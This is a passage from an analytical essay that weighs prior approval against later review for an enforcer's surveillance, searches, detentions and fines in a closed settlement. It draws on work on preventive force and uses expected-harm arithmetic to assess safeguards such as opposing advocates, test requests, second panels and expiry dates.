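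Critics attacked the scheme for other reasons. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a moral critique in the same journal, disputes the claim that preventive force can sometimes be justified. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018) objects that the debate has given little attention to what follows a preventive war, even though whether the war is proportionate depends partly on whether a just peace can follow. For the same reason, an enforcer that asks to detain the settlement's elders should have to say who will run the school and the food store the next morning.

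Buchanan and Keohane accept that waiting usually brings better evidence but leaves fewer options. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then it was harder to stop. But for an enforcer, acting on a prediction is the easiest case for requiring approval first. If it expects the elders to lock the gate next month, it has time to ask, so it should never claim an emergency exception for a breach that hasn't begun and isn't imminent.

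*Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later paper by Buchanan and Keohane, looks for ways to supplement the Security Council. A pluralist framework could use a simple form of precommitment, in which each community agrees when it joins to a list of conditions that would let an independent visitor in without a new ruling. One condition could be a year in which nobody left. The settlement would have met that condition six months ago, and the visitor could have spoken to members in private before anybody considered a raid.

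### Matching the check to the act

The enforcer can take four kinds of action, which differ in how much later review can undo, how likely anyone is to notice a mistake, and how much harm waiting would do.

| Act | Check before | Check after |
|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Approved rules, renewed every year | Random audits of logs the enforcer can't edit |
| Searching | Approval of each search | A report of what it found, and compensation for mistakes |
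| Restraining people or equipment | Approval if planned; in an emergency, a request within 24 hours | Automatic end without approval, and a review of every case |
| Imposing a penalty | A hearing with the community present | An appeal that can cancel and refund |

Watching a public road does little harm each time and happens too often for case-by-case approval. But few people would notice a mistake, so reviewers have to rely on audits. The enforcer should also need search approval when it combines electricity use, purchases and phone records to learn what it would otherwise have learned by going inside.

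Judged by error rates, whether searches need prior approval is a closer call than one might expect. In the earlier illustration, a needless search of the settlement did harm of 1 and leaving captives behind did harm of 4. Suppose that sound searches find captives half of the time and unfounded ones never do. The average sound search then has a net benefit of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Assume, as before, that prior approval loses 2% of the benefit through delay and wrongly refuses 1% of sound requests. If none of the harm can be undone and 5% of requests are unfounded, the reviewer must refuse at least 85% of the unfounded requests for prior approval to be worthwhile. If 20% of requests are unfounded, refusing 18% of them is enough.

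Planned detentions are much easier to decide. If sound detentions are right nine times in ten, each is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2. A reviewer then needs to refuse only 7% of unfounded requests, even if just 5% of requests are unfounded.

The case for approving each search therefore depends partly on how often the enforcer would search without good grounds. A new enforcer has no record, so it makes sense to start by requiring approval for every search and counting the requests that lack good grounds. If very few do, the framework could let the enforcer make some milder searches, such as checking the gatehouse log, under approved rules. It should still require individual approval for reading private letters, which does more harm.

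When guards are beating someone, waiting for approval loses far more than 30% of the benefit of intervening, and no reviewer is good enough to make up for that. The enforcer should act first and apply for approval afterward. Most detentions are less urgent. If investigators have watched the elders for a month and are planning to arrest them, they have had time to ask for approval.

A fine is the least urgent intervention and the easiest to reverse. Suppose that a wrongful fine does harm of 20 and that later review undoes 90% of it. Even a perfect reviewer who checked fines beforehand would prevent only 0.1 of harm per request, while wrongly refusing one sound fine in a hundred would lose 0.19, if a sound fine is worth 20 as before. On error rates alone, a framework could fine first and review later. But the enforcer can try again with better evidence after a refusal, so most of that 0.19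 isn't really lost. A fine can also wait, so almost nothing is lost by honouring the elders' claim to be heard first. A prison sentence needs a full trial first, because the years served can't be given back.

### What each safeguard adds

Requiring approval first is worthwhile only if the reviewers keep refusing unfounded requests. An opposing advocate, planted test requests, a second panel and expiry dates could all help, though their drawbacks differ.

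In the original example, an opposing advocate who raises the share of unfounded requests refused from 50% to 80% saves 0.75 per request. An extra delay that destroyed another 4% of the benefit would cancel that gain, so the advocate needs a deadline. The advocate also partly makes up for the community's lack of a hearing when holding one would spoil the search.

A second panel can be less useful than it looks. Suppose an intervention needs approval from two panels, each of which independently refuses 80% of unfounded requests. Together they stop 96% of those requests, but they also refuse almost twice as many sound ones as a single panel, and take twice as long if they sit one after the other. With that delay, adding the second panel lowers the net saving per request from 1.43 to 1.28 in the original example, but raises it from 3.43 to 3.68 when nothing can be undone. If both panels read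 the file at the same time, the second is worth adding in both situations. All of this assumes that the panels make different mistakes, which is unlikely if both read only the enforcer's file.

Expiry dates limit the damage from mistaken approvals. If permission to monitor the settlement lasts three months instead of a year and the reviewers refuse to renew it, a mistaken approval does about a quarter as much harm. But the surveillance court renewed the Carter Page wiretap three times, so whoever decides on a renewal should start from the underlying records instead of the enforcer's last request.

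Planted requests measure whether the other safeguards work, though they don't catch bad requests in the real queue. Rost's argument about oversight implies that those safeguards could all fail together if the people running them can't follow what the enforcer does. An advocate and two panels would be little better than one tired magistrate if none of them could tell a real satellite image from one the enforcer had misread. If planted requests regularly got past all of them, the framework should withdraw the enforcer's power to make irreversible interventions on that kind of evidence until someone could test it. Expiry dates would still work in the meantime, since permission to search the gatehouse for two days would end on time even if nobody had understood why the enforcer wanted it.
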